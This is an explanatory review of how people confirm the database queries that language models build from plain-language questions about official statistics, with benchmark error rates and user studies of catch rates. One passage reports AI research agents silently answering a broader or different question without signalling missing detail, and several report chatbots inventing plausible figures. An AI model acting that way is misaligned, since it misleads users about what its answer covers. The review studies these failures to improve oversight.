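# Human confirmation of AI-generated data queries: what reviewers check and how many errors they catch

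## What the confirmation step is and where it is used

Human confirmation of AI-generated data queries is a safeguard in systems that let people question a database in ordinary language. A user types a question, and a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT) turns it into settings for a database query, such as a country, an industry and a span of years. Some systems then add a confirmation step, in which the user sees the settings and must approve or change them before the query runs. The reviewer is usually the person who asked the question.

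Each setting, such as country = Germany or period = 2015 to 2025, is a parameter. Together the parameters make up a structured query, a request in a formal language or API format that a database executes exactly as written. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program request data from another. Much of the research on this kind of translation concerns text-to-SQL, in which the model writes the query in SQL, the standard database query language.

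Lageweg, Goes and colleagues (2026), in *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics*, give an example from the tables of Statistics Netherlands. A user wants the average number of pupils at small Roman Catholic primary schools in 2003 and 2004. The correct SQL averages one column of pupil numbers and applies four filters: the two school years, a code for primary schools, a code for Roman Catholic schools, and the code A041906, which stands for schools with fewer than 101 pupils. The user didn't specify a cutoff, but the query needs a code for "small", and a user who got back only the answer, 13,755, would not learn that "small" meant fewer than 101 pupils.

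### How a question becomes a query

The main example of this design in official statistics is StatGPT, a query assistant that the software company EPAM built with the International Monetary Fund (IMF). StatGPT's *CLAUDE.md*, a file of working notes for an AI coding tool, lists six steps between the question and the data.

Suppose a user asks, "How has manufacturing output in Germany grown since 2015?" The first step tidies the wording. The second extracts places and dates, here Germany and the period since 2015. The third searches a catalogue by keyword and by similarity of meaning to find the indicator, the quantity the user wants measured. The system then picks a dataset and checks that it has figures for that indicator, place and period. The last step sends the query and formats the result.

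The model also has to decide whatever the user left unspecified. How much that is depends on how agencies organise their data. Most large statistical agencies use SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata Exchange, ISO 17369), the standard for describing and sharing their datasets. EPAM (2024) lists its backers as the Bank for International Settlements, the European Central Bank (ECB), Eurostat, the IMF, the OECD, the UN Statistics Division and the World Bank.

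An SDMX dataset has a fixed set of dimensions, which are the categories the agency uses to organise it, such as country, industry, indicator and time. Each coded dimension has a code list that pairs every permitted code with a plain label, such as DE with Germany. A query supplies codes for the dimensions in a fixed order. For example, the imfapi software package by Smith and Scheuch builds requests to the IMF's data service by putting the dimensions in the order given in the dataset's definition, and it sets the time range separately.

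A series key is compact and hard to read. *Supporting users in seeking data on the ECB data portal* (Petracca, De Benedictis and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of German inflation, for which the key is ICP.M.DE.N.000000.4.ANR. From left to right, the elements mean the consumer price dataset, monthly figures, Germany, no seasonal adjustment, all goods and services, Eurostat as the source, and the annual rate of change. Someone who asks about inflation in Germany names only one of these seven elements, the country, and hints at two more.

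If a query leaves a dimension open, the database returns a separate series for every value, and someone still has to decide which series answers the question. ondata's *SDMX Explorer*, a set of instructions that teaches an AI assistant to search SDMX databases, warns that a valid code from a code list may return nothing because the dataset has no figures for it. StatGPT's availability check removes combinations of codes that do not exist in the dataset, but it cannot detect a combination that exists and is wrong.

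### The German manufacturing question, parameter by parameter

The question about German manufacturing looks specific. Written out as a query, it needs at least seven parameters.

| Parameter | What the user said | A reasonable choice | Another choice a database could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | "Germany" | Germany | Euro area |
| Industry | "manufacturing" | Manufacturing | All industry, including mining and energy |
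| Indicator | "output" | Gross value added | Turnover |
| Price basis | nothing | Constant prices | Current prices |
| Seasonal adjustment | nothing | Adjusted | Unadjusted |
| Frequency | nothing | Quarterly | Annual |
| Period | "since 2015" | 2015 to 2025 | 2016 to 2025 |

Only the country and the industry translate more or less directly into the query. "Output" could refer to several technical measures, such as gross value added, which is what factories produce minus the materials and services they buy in, or turnover, which is what they sell. These two measures don't necessarily move together. "Since 2015" gives a starting year but doesn't specify whether 2015 itself is included or when the period ends.

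The user gave no indication of price basis, seasonal adjustment or frequency, so any value the model enters for these parameters is an unstated assumption. Current prices count price rises as growth, and German factory prices rose steeply in 2021 and 2022, so a series in current prices will show much more growth than one in constant prices. Seasonal adjustment matters if somebody compares the first quarter of 2015 with the last quarter of 2025, because part of the difference in unadjusted data is due to the time of year. It would hardly matter in annual data, so a reviewer also needs to know the frequency to judge the seasonal adjustment setting.

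### Why agencies have the model write a query

The obvious alternative is to ask a chatbot for the number itself. Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026), in *StatGPT*, the IMF's paper on the system, tried that with ChatGPT. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the details. The prompt asked for a table of economic growth rates in the G7 countries from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest issue of the *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF's regular forecast publication. The IMF team entered it 25 times in three set-ups:

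- ten times in one conversation, where 34% of the responses were correct;
- once in each of ten separate conversations, where 17% were correct;
- five times in one conversation with the publication itself loaded, where 14% were correct.

The percentages presumably refer to individual growth rates, of which a full table has 56, because ten runs cannot yield 34% or 17% if each table counts as either right or wrong. The comparison between set-ups is less reliable than the overall result. Repeated answers within one conversation tend to copy each other, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten independent trials, and the third set-up had only five such runs. That is too little evidence to conclude that loading the source document makes ChatGPT worse. The test also used a single prompt and a product that has changed quickly, so it is a weak measure of today's chatbots. It does show why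 a statistical agency would not want to depend on a model to reproduce a table, even when the model has been given the right one.

Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* describes a separate trial that supports the same conclusion. Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness asked several AI systems for an official figure on gross domestic product in 1973, and most gave a wrong answer or refused. One was right on the first attempt and another on the second, with an identical prompt. Repeating the question was likely to produce a different number.

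Wrong figures of this sort are rarely obvious. Tebrake (2025), in *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT*, shows a case in which an AI tool returned a debt figure of 117.1. The *World Economic Outlook* of October 2024 listed gross debt as 123.256 and net debt as 97.594. The invented number falls between the two, so few readers would question it. Tebrake fears that people will ignore the disclaimer and use such tools anyway, because they are easy to use and the results look plausible.

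With a structured query, the model writes only the request, and the agency's database supplies the published figure. According to the IMF's summary of the paper by Tebrake and colleagues, that figure will be exact "every time". Anyone can run the same query again and get the same figure until the agency revises its data. The statistical office also keeps its existing controls. *Responsible AI in Official Statistics with Cantabular* (2026) describes a system for confidential records about individuals in which the model only translates the user's words into a formal query. Established software does the arithmetic and applies the rules that stop a table from revealing facts about identifiable people.

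### An exact figure can answer a different question

The IMF's promise covers only the step from query to figure, so the model can still go wrong when it turns the question into a query. If it chooses current prices for German manufacturing, the database will return official, exact figures that overstate the growth the user asked about. This is a silent error, meaning a wrong query that runs without warning and returns a plausible result. In one respect it is worse than an invented number, because a user who checks the figure against the source will find that it matches.

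Tebrake's debt example illustrates this problem. Both 123.256 and 97.594 are genuine figures, and which one is right depends on whether the user meant gross or net debt. Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, a commentary on the IMF paper, describes a similar case in which a system equates "inflation" with whichever price indicator is most readily available. The commentary attributes this to thin metadata, the descriptions that agencies attach to their series. Better descriptions would surely help, but no description of a price index can show which index a particular user meant.

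A label can also hide an important difference. Lageweg and colleagues point out that "green energy" includes biomass in one table of the Dutch data and excludes it in another. An SDMX slide deck, *From Natural Language to Structured Solr Queries using LLMs* (2024), contains a smaller discrepancy. Its example query on Australian emissions searches dataset titles for sulfur dioxide but filters the pollutant by sulphur oxides, a slightly wider class of gases. That may be the best match in the database, but a user who cares about the distinction would still need to see it.

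Lageweg and colleagues tested four current models, including GPT 6 Sol and Claude 5 Sonnet, on questions about Dutch official statistics. Even when the models were given the correct tables, 18% to 23% of their queries for English questions lacked a dimension filter that the correct query had, as did 27% to 35% of those for Dutch questions. In most of these cases, the model had used a wrong code instead of the right one. Only 1% to 8% of the English queries failed to run. All four models chose wrong dimension values on 45 of 307 English questions, so switching between them would not have fixed those errors.

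The paper also reports that at most 16% of answers matched the expected output in full. This is a poor measure of how often parameters were wrong, because many of the failures were correct figures in a table with different columns from the expected one. The share of questions for which a model selected exactly the right data is more informative. With the correct tables supplied, it ranged from 31% for the weakest model to 70% for GPT 6 Sol.

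Those results may even overstate how well the models would handle real users' questions. A language model drafted the questions from finished queries, and four experts at Statistics Netherlands then corrected them. The experts noticed that the English drafts tended to spell out every detail of the expected answer. People with a real question leave things out, as the user interested in German manufacturing did, so a model has more gaps to fill.

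### What a StatGPT user sees, and when

In the slides, Tebrake promises "a query that you control", which sounds like a confirmation step, but does not explain what that control involves. StatGPT's documentation describes something looser than approval.

EPAM presented the first version of the system in October 2023 and released the second in November 2024 to the organisations behind SDMX and some national statistical offices. More than 100 of their representatives evaluated the second version on eight public datasets. EPAM reported that the feedback was positive, but this does not show how many queries were wrong.

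A later version runs on a portal for the Global Trusted Data Commons, a proposed common index of official statistics. The *GTDC Portal User Guide* describes a user asking for the unemployment rate in the United States over the last five years, and the system responding with the data and a source reference without first showing an approval screen. The user can then open "View Processing Steps" to see the operations behind the result, or switch to "Advanced View" to see the filters for country, indicator and period. The user can change any filter, click Apply and get a new result.

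The guide's sample filters cover US unemployment from 1 January 2020 to 31 December 2025, which is six years. If they belong to the query about the last five years, the system returned a year too many, and a user who never opened Advanced View could easily miss that.

In some cases StatGPT does ask first. In the guide's example, a user requests Japan's government debt for 2023, and the assistant finds two candidate datasets and asks which one to use. The first, which the assistant recommends for a general overview, has government debt in domestic currency and as a percentage of GDP. The second covers portfolio investment in government debt securities. The user picks the second, and the assistant asks for the counterpart countries, explaining that these are the places where Japan holds its investments.

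The conversation is no longer about the user's question, which was how much the Japanese government owes. The second dataset covers what investors in Japan have lent to governments elsewhere. Both options were listed as Japan's government debt, and the difference is clear only from the follow-up question. The exchange is an illustration in a manual, so it isn't evidence of how real users behave. It shows that a system can consult its user before retrieval, get a clear answer, and still be about to retrieve an exact figure for the wrong thing.

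On this evidence, StatGPT has no general confirmation step. It asks a clarifying question when it finds more than one suitable dataset or lacks a value it needs. Otherwise it retrieves the data, and the user can inspect and correct the filters afterwards. The user guide is the stronger evidence for this, because it follows a query from the user's question to the result. The six steps in the developers' notes don't include user approval either, but they also omit the clarifying questions, so they are weak evidence that no approval step exists. The guide describes one portal, apparently a test version, and another installation of StatGPT could well show an approval screen before running the query.

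This distinction matters when citing StatGPT as a precedent, because a clarifying question covers only the choices that the system has flagged as ambiguous. If the model chooses current prices for German manufacturing without detecting any ambiguity, the user gets no question and has to look for the mistake unprompted.

### Whether other systems ask

The ECB prototype that Petracca and colleagues describe has no user confirmation step. It first rewrites the question, so that "inflation" becomes "inflation rate" and "last year" becomes 2024, and splits a question about two countries into two questions. It then searches an index of the 1,000 most requested series. A model inserts the dates and the keys of the best-matching series into a fixed SQL template, and the database returns the values.

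At the end, another model, the "judge", rates how well the draft answer fits the original question. If the rating is poor, the system searches again among some 300,000 series, and if that fails too, it reports that it has found no suitable dataset. If the search succeeds, the user sees a description of the series, a link to its page on the ECB's portal and up to five alternative series. This gives the user a decent basis for checking, but only once the answer has arrived. The judge is also limited because it can compare the answer only with what the user wrote. It can detect that an answer about France does not fit a question about Germany, but it cannot determine whether a user who wrote "inflation" wanted the overall rate or the rate without food and energy.

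ondata's instructions for SDMX databases come much closer to a confirmation step. The assistant has to present three to five candidate datasets, explain what each can and cannot answer, recommend one, and then wait. After the user has chosen, it describes in plain language the dimensions that have more than one possible value and asks which countries, period and other filters the user wants. Only then does it fetch data, beginning with the latest value of each series so that the user can see whether the columns and units make sense before downloading the rest.

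This differs from approving a finished set of parameters, because the user makes the choices and the model carries them out. For German manufacturing, the assistant would have to ask the user about price basis and seasonal adjustment if the dataset offered more than one value for them and they were relevant to the user's question. This makes the conversation longer, and a user who has never heard of seasonal adjustment may accept whatever the assistant recommends. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and asking the user to choose does not prevent it. The instructions include no data on how well people choose.

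Agencies are opening their databases to software that queries them on a person's behalf. The United Nations has replaced its UNdata portal with one built with Google, and 24matins' *Les statistiques de l'ONU se mettent à l'heure de l'IA* (2026) describes the new portal as meant for AI agents as well as people. The World Bank's *DECDG AI for Data* describes a programme that includes work on the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI applications to outside data. An agency that gives this kind of access receives a structured query and may have no contact with the person behind it. Whoever built the agent then decides whether anyone sees the parameters before the query runs.

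## The errors a reviewer has to catch

Almost any parameter in a statistical query can be wrong while the query still runs and returns a genuine official figure. Anyone who reads the parameter list can spot some of these errors. Others are noticeable only to a reader who knows how the agency defines its terms, and some do not appear on the screen at all.

### How the indicator, country and industry go wrong

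Everyday economic words can usually refer to several official indicators. Tebrake's slides list eleven series that could answer a request for growth and inflation figures, including two versions of the US consumer price index, a price index for personal consumption and the GDP deflator. A consumer price index tracks the prices households pay. The GDP deflator tracks the prices of everything a country produces, including exports and machinery, so the two can give different inflation rates for the same year.

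"Government debt" has the same problem, because the label can mean either gross or net debt. Gross debt is everything a government owes, and net debt subtracts the financial assets it holds. In the slides' example, the gross figure is 26% higher than the net one.

With growth, the usual confusion is between nominal figures, which include price rises, and real figures, which exclude them:

real growth = (1 + nominal growth) / (1 + price increase) − 1

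Suppose the value of German factory production rose by 40% while factory prices rose by 30%. Real growth is then 1.40 / 1.30 − 1, or about 7.7%. A user who wanted real growth but received the nominal series would see 40%, about five times the correct figure.

A group of countries is easier to get wrong than a single country, because its membership can change. *Large Language Models and SDMX* (Benedetti, 2024) gives an example in which a model writes filters for a question about particle pollution from industries in "the European Community" in May 2015. The model picks the EU28 as the region, which is sensible because the EU had 28 members that month. The EU28 would be a poor choice for a series that runs to the present, because the United Kingdom left in 2020.

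"EU27" is ambiguous too. It can mean the union since 2020 or the union of 2007 to 2013, which included the UK but not Croatia. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, has separate codes for the two, EU27_2020 and EU27_2007. If a query joins EU28 figures up to 2019 to EU27 figures from 2020, almost any total will drop because the UK is no longer included. Similar changes happen within countries. Lageweg and colleagues point out that a Dutch municipality can have its own figures one year and be part of a larger municipality the next.

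In Benedetti's example, the model also turns "industries" into "industrial combustion". That presumably leaves out dust from activities that burn no fuel, such as crushing stone. Industry codes are hierarchical, and a model can easily pick a broader or narrower category than the user meant, such as all industry or only car-making for a question about manufacturing.

Agencies also revise the tree itself. In the European classification, NACE, the letter D meant manufacturing until about 2008. In NACE Rev. 2, the next version, manufacturing is C, and D is the supply of electricity and gas. A model that applied the old letter to a newer dataset would retrieve figures for power companies. The two manufacturing categories also differ slightly, because publishing moved from manufacturing to information and communication.

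### Periods, versions and datasets

Benedetti's model replaces May 2015 with the second quarter of 2015, so the answer would cover April to June. A reviewer could spot that by reading the filters. Errors in fiscal years are harder to spot. Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, tested AI models on a database of company accounts. One question was about revenue in the fiscal year that ended in March 2023, and the model used the label "2023FY". The database names each fiscal year after the calendar year in which it starts, so the right label was "2022FY". The model therefore retrieved revenue for the wrong year. A reviewer who saw "2023FY" next to that question would probably have approved the query.

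Official figures also have a vintage, the date on which the agency published that version of the number. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) reports that each US GDP figure is revised 10.3 times on average, and each payroll employment figure 12.9 times. A researcher studying what a central bank knew in 2019 needs the figures as they stood then, while most other users want the latest version. Archives often hold both versions. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) presents a benchmark that the software company Databricks built from almost a century of US Treasury Bulletins. The paper attributes part of the benchmark's difficulty to later bulletins, which often revise earlier figures.

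A query for a forecast also has to select the right announcement. Kim and Huang asked for the low end of the revenue forecast that Domo, a software company, had published by 11 March 2021 for its next fiscal quarter. The correct answer was $56.5 million. The database files forecasts by the period in which the company announced them, but models commonly looked under the quarter being forecast and found $60 million, which came from a later announcement.

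The OECD's *Protecting data quality in the AI era of official statistics* (2026) warns that a revision footnote may not make it from the agency to the user, and that a superseded series can stay in circulation. It supports this only by analogy, citing a study in which ChatGPT assessed 217 retracted research articles 30 times each and never mentioned a retraction. A query to an agency's own database will normally return the current version, so the risk is greater with copies of the data held elsewhere.

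A model can also choose the wrong dataset, even if every parameter it sets is sensible. Tebrake's slides name twenty possible sources for growth and inflation figures on the G7 countries, from the OECD and national statistical offices to commercial services. Even within a single agency, Statistics Netherlands, Lageweg and colleagues found regional tables whose descriptions are nearly identical except for the year.

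### Parameters that the user never mentioned

Any of these parameters can also be an unstated assumption. In *Constrained LLM-Based Query Generation for Question Answering on Official Statistics*, Kouwenhoven, Lageweg and Kruit (2024) wrote such assumptions into fixed rules for an earlier system at Statistics Netherlands. If the user gives no period, the system uses the latest one. If the user gives no place, it uses the largest area, usually the whole country. For any other missing dimension, it uses the total, or prompts the user if there is no total.

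A designer can list these reasonable defaults in advance because they never vary, but they can still be wrong. A user who asks how many pupils attend Dutch schools, but means primary schools, will get the total for all schools. If the dataset for the German manufacturing question treated price basis as a dimension, the system would have to ask the user which basis to use, because there is no total of current and constant prices.

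A language model without such rules may fill the gap without asking. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) tested three AI research agents, which search for sources and write a report, on requests that lacked some necessary detail. The agents sometimes gave a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, and they usually did not signal that anything was missing. This is the same behaviour as choosing current prices without telling the user, but its frequency may differ because writing a report is a different task from filling in a query.

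### What a reviewer could notice

Suppose the person asking about German manufacturing wanted seasonally adjusted real growth in gross value added. The confirmation screen shows four parameters: country, industry, indicator and period. The table sorts some possible errors by what the reviewer would need in order to notice them.

| Error | What the screen shows | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
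| Euro area in place of Germany | "Country: Euro area" | The label |
| Start date ten years too early | "Period: 2005 to 2025" | The label |
| Mining and energy included | "Industry: Mining, manufacturing and energy" | The label |
| Output in place of gross value added | "Indicator: Output" | The definition |
| Manufacturing under the older classification | "Industry: Manufacturing" | The definition |
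| Current prices in place of constant prices | Nothing | A line for price basis |
| Unadjusted in place of seasonally adjusted | Nothing | A line for seasonal adjustment |
| An outdated version of the figures | Nothing | The publication date |

Some errors are visible from the label because it directly contradicts the question. For example, the user wrote "Germany" and the screen shows the euro area. The reviewer has to read carefully to catch these errors but doesn't need to know statistics.

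"Indicator: Output" is harder to catch because it repeats the user's own word. In national accounts, output is the value of what producers make, including the materials and services they bought from others. If German carmakers buy more of their parts from abroad, their output can grow while their value added stays flat. A reviewer needs the definition to see that the indicator is wrong, but has no reason to look up such a familiar word. "EU27" and "2023FY" are misleading in the same way.

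If the model used current prices, all four parameters on this screen could still be correct, and even a very careful reviewer would approve the query because the screen doesn't show the error. Someone might notice it after the query was confirmed, if the growth rate looked implausibly high or the results table gave the unit.

The same wrong parameter can be obvious, obscure or invisible, depending on what the screen shows and who is reading it. Adding the line "Prices: current" would let an economist spot the mistake from the label. Someone else might take "current prices" to mean today's price level and wrongly conclude that the figures were already adjusted for inflation, so that reader would also need the definition.

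Assumptions that the question leaves unstated are hard to check even when they appear on the screen. A reviewer can compare "Country: Euro area" with the word "Germany" in the question, but the question has no mention of seasonal adjustment. To check "Seasonal adjustment: none", the reviewer has to decide, perhaps for the first time, whether they want adjusted data.

### How often current models make these errors

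The most direct evidence comes from LOCuST, a benchmark that Lageweg and colleagues published in November 2026. It has 2,559 questions in English and Dutch, each with a correct query, and covers 2,241 tables from Statistics Netherlands. The researchers set aside 308 English and 299 Dutch questions for testing and gave the models three tasks: finding the right tables, writing a query when given the right tables, and doing both in sequence. The models that wrote the queries were GPT 6 Sol, Claude 5 Sonnet and Qwen 3.8-27B, all from 2026, and Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025.

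The main score, observation F1, measures how far the indicators and codes in the model's query overlap with those in the correct one. Precision P is the share of the model's choices that are correct, and recall R is the share of the correct choices that the model made. The score is 2PR / (P + R), or zero if no indicator matches. For example, the correct query for the question about small Roman Catholic primary schools has one indicator and five codes. A model that gets only the code for "small" wrong has five out of six right, so P, R and the score are all 0.83, but the answer is about schools of the wrong size. An average score of 0.87 therefore does not mean that 87% of the queries were right.

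With the correct tables supplied, GPT 6 Sol averaged 0.87 on the English questions and Claude 5 Sonnet 0.84. When the system also had to find the tables, the averages fell to 0.62 and 0.57. Much of that drop comes from the search. The models received only the top five results, and the better of the two search methods included all the necessary tables in those five for only 65% of English questions and 56% of Dutch ones. For a reviewer, the name of the dataset is therefore at least as important as the filters. Even on questions that required only a simple value from one table, the four models averaged just 0.66.

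The next table breaks down the errors on English questions when the models already had the right tables. The figures are percentages of queries, and one query can appear in several rows.

| Error | GPT 6 Sol | Claude 5 Sonnet | Qwen 3.8-27B | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected indicator missing | 8.4 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 15.6 |
| Unexpected indicator added | 9.0 | 10.6 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
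| Expected dimension filter missing | 17.7 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 22.8 |
| Unexpected dimension filter added | 14.2 | 20.6 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| Wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 4.6 | 8.6 | 11.5 | 19.9 |

Every model made more dimension errors than indicator errors, partly because a query usually has more dimensions than indicators. An added filter can be harmless, for instance if it selects a total that the correct query obtains in another way.

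A query can use the correct codes and still return a wrong answer. With all four models, both languages and both query-writing tasks pooled, only 76% of the queries that ran and selected exactly the right data also returned exactly the right numbers. The observation score doesn't cover calculations or range conditions, so a query can score 1 and still add up figures it should have averaged. Some of the other 24% may have returned extra numbers alongside the right ones. Still, a reviewer who checked every code on the screen could approve a wrong query if the screen left out the calculation.

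### Better descriptions remove many wrong filters

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) reports a smaller test of another 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5, apparently the one that Lageweg and colleagues call Claude 5 Sonnet. The model wrote programs to answer 30 questions from seven Eurostat datasets, with three runs per question under each of four conditions. In the plainest condition, the model had only the question, the name of the dataset and instructions for formatting the answer. Of the 90 programs written in that condition, 71 ran, and 46 of those 71 gave a wrong answer without any warning, a silent error rate of 65%. The filters were wrong in 39 of the 46.

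Necula then gave the model a card that described the dataset's dimensions, codes and units. The silent error rate fell to 33%, and only four programs had wrong filters. In the last two conditions, the model had the card and could make up to three attempts if a program failed to run or produced badly formatted output. The rate fell to 23% and 21%, largely because more programs ran. The number of silent errors fell only from 23 with the card alone to 21 and 18, since a program that retrieves the wrong data but runs and formats its output correctly does not trigger a retry.

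Most of the errors that remained after retries were outside the filters. Two or three programs per condition still had wrong filters, while six or seven had the wrong unit and six to nine returned a result of the wrong form. A typical unit error is confusing percentages with percentage points. If unemployment rises from 4% to 5%, the increase is one percentage point, but 25% in relative terms. A reviewer who checked only the country, indicator and period could not catch this error.

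A good description may not solve the filter problem. Necula used only 30 questions, and they named the dataset. Lageweg and colleagues also supplied labels, units and lists of codes, but their models still missed an expected filter in about a fifth of English queries. They used far more tables, often very wide ones, which is probably closer to what a real statistical office has.

### Evidence from other databases and older models

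Kim and Huang tested models from late 2025 on questions about company accounts. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.5 with access to the database, answered 90.8% of 500 questions correctly. Of its 46 errors, 29 involved the wrong period and nine the wrong series, such as gross instead of net production. Accuracy was about 96% for companies whose fiscal year ends in December and 65% for non-US companies whose year ends in March, but the second group had only 17 questions.

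Kim and Huang argue that explaining the database's naming conventions to the model could remove nearly two thirds of the remaining errors. This is plausible, since the models generally understood the question but misread the label. However, Kim and Huang did not test it, and they work for Daloopa, which sells the database. Official statistics mostly follow the calendar year, so confusion between fiscal and calendar years should be less common there. It could still arise in queries about government budgets, which run from April to March in Japan and India.

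The kinds of error look similar in general-purpose databases. *UniQL* (2026) tested models on several SQL dialects and examined the failures of its best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). In most dialects, the main problems were wrong filter values and wrong tables or columns in queries that otherwise looked plausible. The oldest figures on official statistics come from Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024). The best versions of their system chose the right table for 63% of questions and the right indicator for 42%. They used a small model with 7 billion weights, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

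Better models will not necessarily make reviewers' work easier. In *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model, on database questions that experts had corrected. It scored 93% and 94% on two versions of a standard benchmark, about the same as the 93% human score they used for comparison. They also found that testing a query by comparing results alone had an average false positive rate of 32.8%, because a wrong query can happen to return the right rows. A user who saved such a query and ran it again on new data could get a wrong figure.

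The researchers then examined 64 of the wrong queries that remained. They attributed 20 to defects in the model and 44, or 69%, to ambiguity in the question, where the query matched a reasonable reading but not the expected one. Two of the researchers made these judgements by hand, and others might classify some queries differently. If the judgements are roughly right, a reviewer who did not ask the original question could not tell whether most of those queries were wrong.

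## How often people catch a wrong query

The natural measure of a reviewer is the catch rate, the share of wrong queries that the reviewer notices. False alarms, which are correct queries that the reviewer rejects or changes, also need to be measured, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error but be no help.

To calculate a catch rate, researchers need to know what the model proposed, whether it was right, and what the reviewer did with it. No published study appears to record all of this for a screen of statistical parameters. In the closest experiments, people approved or repaired SQL, chose among plain-language descriptions of queries, or answered a telephone system that read their travel plans back to them.

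### Approving SQL that a model wrote

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025; revised November 2026) compares people who received generated SQL with people who wrote their own. The participants were 20 analysts and graduate students with SQL skills, recruited through the freelancing platform Upwork. Ten used SQL-LLM, the paper's name for a commercial tool built on GPT-4o, and ten used an ordinary SQL editor. Everyone attempted the same 12 questions on databases about books, geography and US legislators.

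A SQL-LLM user typed a question, picked from the tables the model suggested, and saw the generated SQL in an editable box. The query ran only after the user pressed Run. This is effectively a confirmation step, except that the user reviews code instead of labelled parameters.

The SQL-LLM users were 31% faster per question than those who wrote SQL by hand, but they answered 46% of questions correctly, against 64%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 39 points worse to 2 points better (p = 0.08). Part of the gap comes from one session in which SQL-LLM timed out on 11 of the 12 questions, and without that participant the figures are 50% and 64%. These results are weak evidence that the tool made people less accurate, but better evidence that having a finished query to review did not make them much more accurate.

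The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with SQL-LLM and 4.2 by hand. These similar rates don't make the two methods equally useful, because users often couldn't tell which answers to discard. The next table shows why. Each group submitted 120 answers.

| Outcome | SQL-LLM | SQL written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 55 | 77 |
| Wrong, with a plausible result | 34 | 26 |
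| Wrong, with an error message | 11 | 12 |
| Wrong, with an empty result | 5 | 2 |
| No answer | 11 | 1 |
| Wrong, but unclear how it failed | 4 | 2 |

The second row shows the silent errors, which make up 28% of the SQL-LLM answers and 22% of those written by hand. In the SQL-LLM cases, someone who could read SQL had a wrong query on the screen, ran it and submitted it.

One question asked how many authors in the book database were named Adam. Four of the ten SQL-LLM users submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Abigail, Ansel and Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. The mistake was one extra % sign. The pattern '%Adam%' matches any name that contains "Adam", while 'Adam%' matches only names that begin with it. Both queries run, and 39 is as believable as 21. A list of the matching names would have revealed the error, but the question asked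 only for a number.

The question also had a flawed hint that, taken literally, excluded Adam-Troy Castro, whom the reference answer included. Six participants followed the hint as written and were marked wrong, five of them in the group that wrote SQL by hand. If those six answers count as correct, the gap between the groups widens to 47% against 68%. Ipeirotis and Zheng also found that they had paired another of the 12 questions with the wrong reference answer, and corrected it before the final grading.

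These results don't give a catch rate, because the tool did not log the model's first query. Suppose all 34 silent errors came from the model. The users' catch rate would be 50% if they had fixed another 34 errors, but 15% if they had fixed only six others. The published results are consistent with both rates, and some users may also have introduced errors into correct queries. Ipeirotis and Zheng name this as the main question their study leaves open, and they acknowledge that users may have gained nothing from checking.

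The SQL-LLM users seem to have checked the queries. Only four of them left recordings clear enough to analyse, but those four looked up tables or columns on nearly every question. Across the whole SQL-LLM group, wrong answers took an average of 456 seconds and correct ones 374, which suggests that users who answered wrongly were more likely to have got stuck than to have run the query without reading it.

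The conditions differed from ordinary use in ways that could raise or lower the share of errors people caught. Every question came with a hint naming the relevant columns and operations, which removed much of the ambiguity a real question would have. Participants received $100 regardless of how many answers they got right, so they had no financial incentive to be accurate. GPT-4o is also well behind current models. A better model would presumably produce fewer wrong queries, but it is unclear how many of the remaining ones users would notice.

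### Repairing queries that people knew were wrong

In an older experiment, reported in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023), 26 people from a university campus tried to fix queries that three text-to-SQL models of the time had got wrong. Nine were novices, ten had some training in SQL and seven were experienced. They each had 45 minutes and got through an average of 22 queries.

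For some queries, participants could only edit the SQL directly. For others, they also had a step-by-step explanation, a diagram or a chatbot that took corrections. Overall, they ended up with a correct query 56% of the time. The rate was 55% with direct editing and between 53% and 60% with the tools, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.82). Difficulty mattered much more, with participants repairing 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones.

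The 56% figure measures how often participants repaired a query after being warned it was wrong, not how often they would catch an error on their own. A tutorial video had shown them how to fix errors, and every query they received contained at least one, so they had to find the error but not decide whether one existed. Someone at a confirmation screen will mostly see correct queries and has to suspect an error without any prompting.

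When cleaning their data, the researchers removed every case in which a participant clicked Next without changing the query (less than 10% of the total). On a confirmation screen, those cases would be wrong queries that the reviewer approved, the outcome a designer most wants to count. Including them would hardly change the repair rate, which would still be at least 50%. Since these cases were so few, participants must have changed more than nine out of ten wrong queries. That would be an excellent catch rate if they had decided for themselves that the queries were wrong.

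Successful repairs took nearly two minutes on average. Few people would probably spend that long on four lines about Germany and manufacturing before clicking "approve".

The paper's most relevant result would be participants' accuracy on wrong filter values, since these are close to wrong parameters. However, one table puts that accuracy at 33% and another at 61%. The tables also disagree on other error types, so only the overall results are usable.

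In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with current AI help. Sixteen people, half of them with less than a year of SQL experience, had up to 20 minutes each to fix long queries they knew were faulty. Most attempted four queries, three with access to ChatGPT and one with only a search engine.

Participants finished 37 of 59 attempts, and 24 of those 37 answers were correct. In the other 13 (35%), participants submitted a wrong query, even though they knew the original contained an error. In three of the finished attempts, the participant did not check the new query. With ChatGPT, 23 of 32 finished answers were correct, compared with one of five with the search engine. Sullivan and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory because there were few attempts without ChatGPT.

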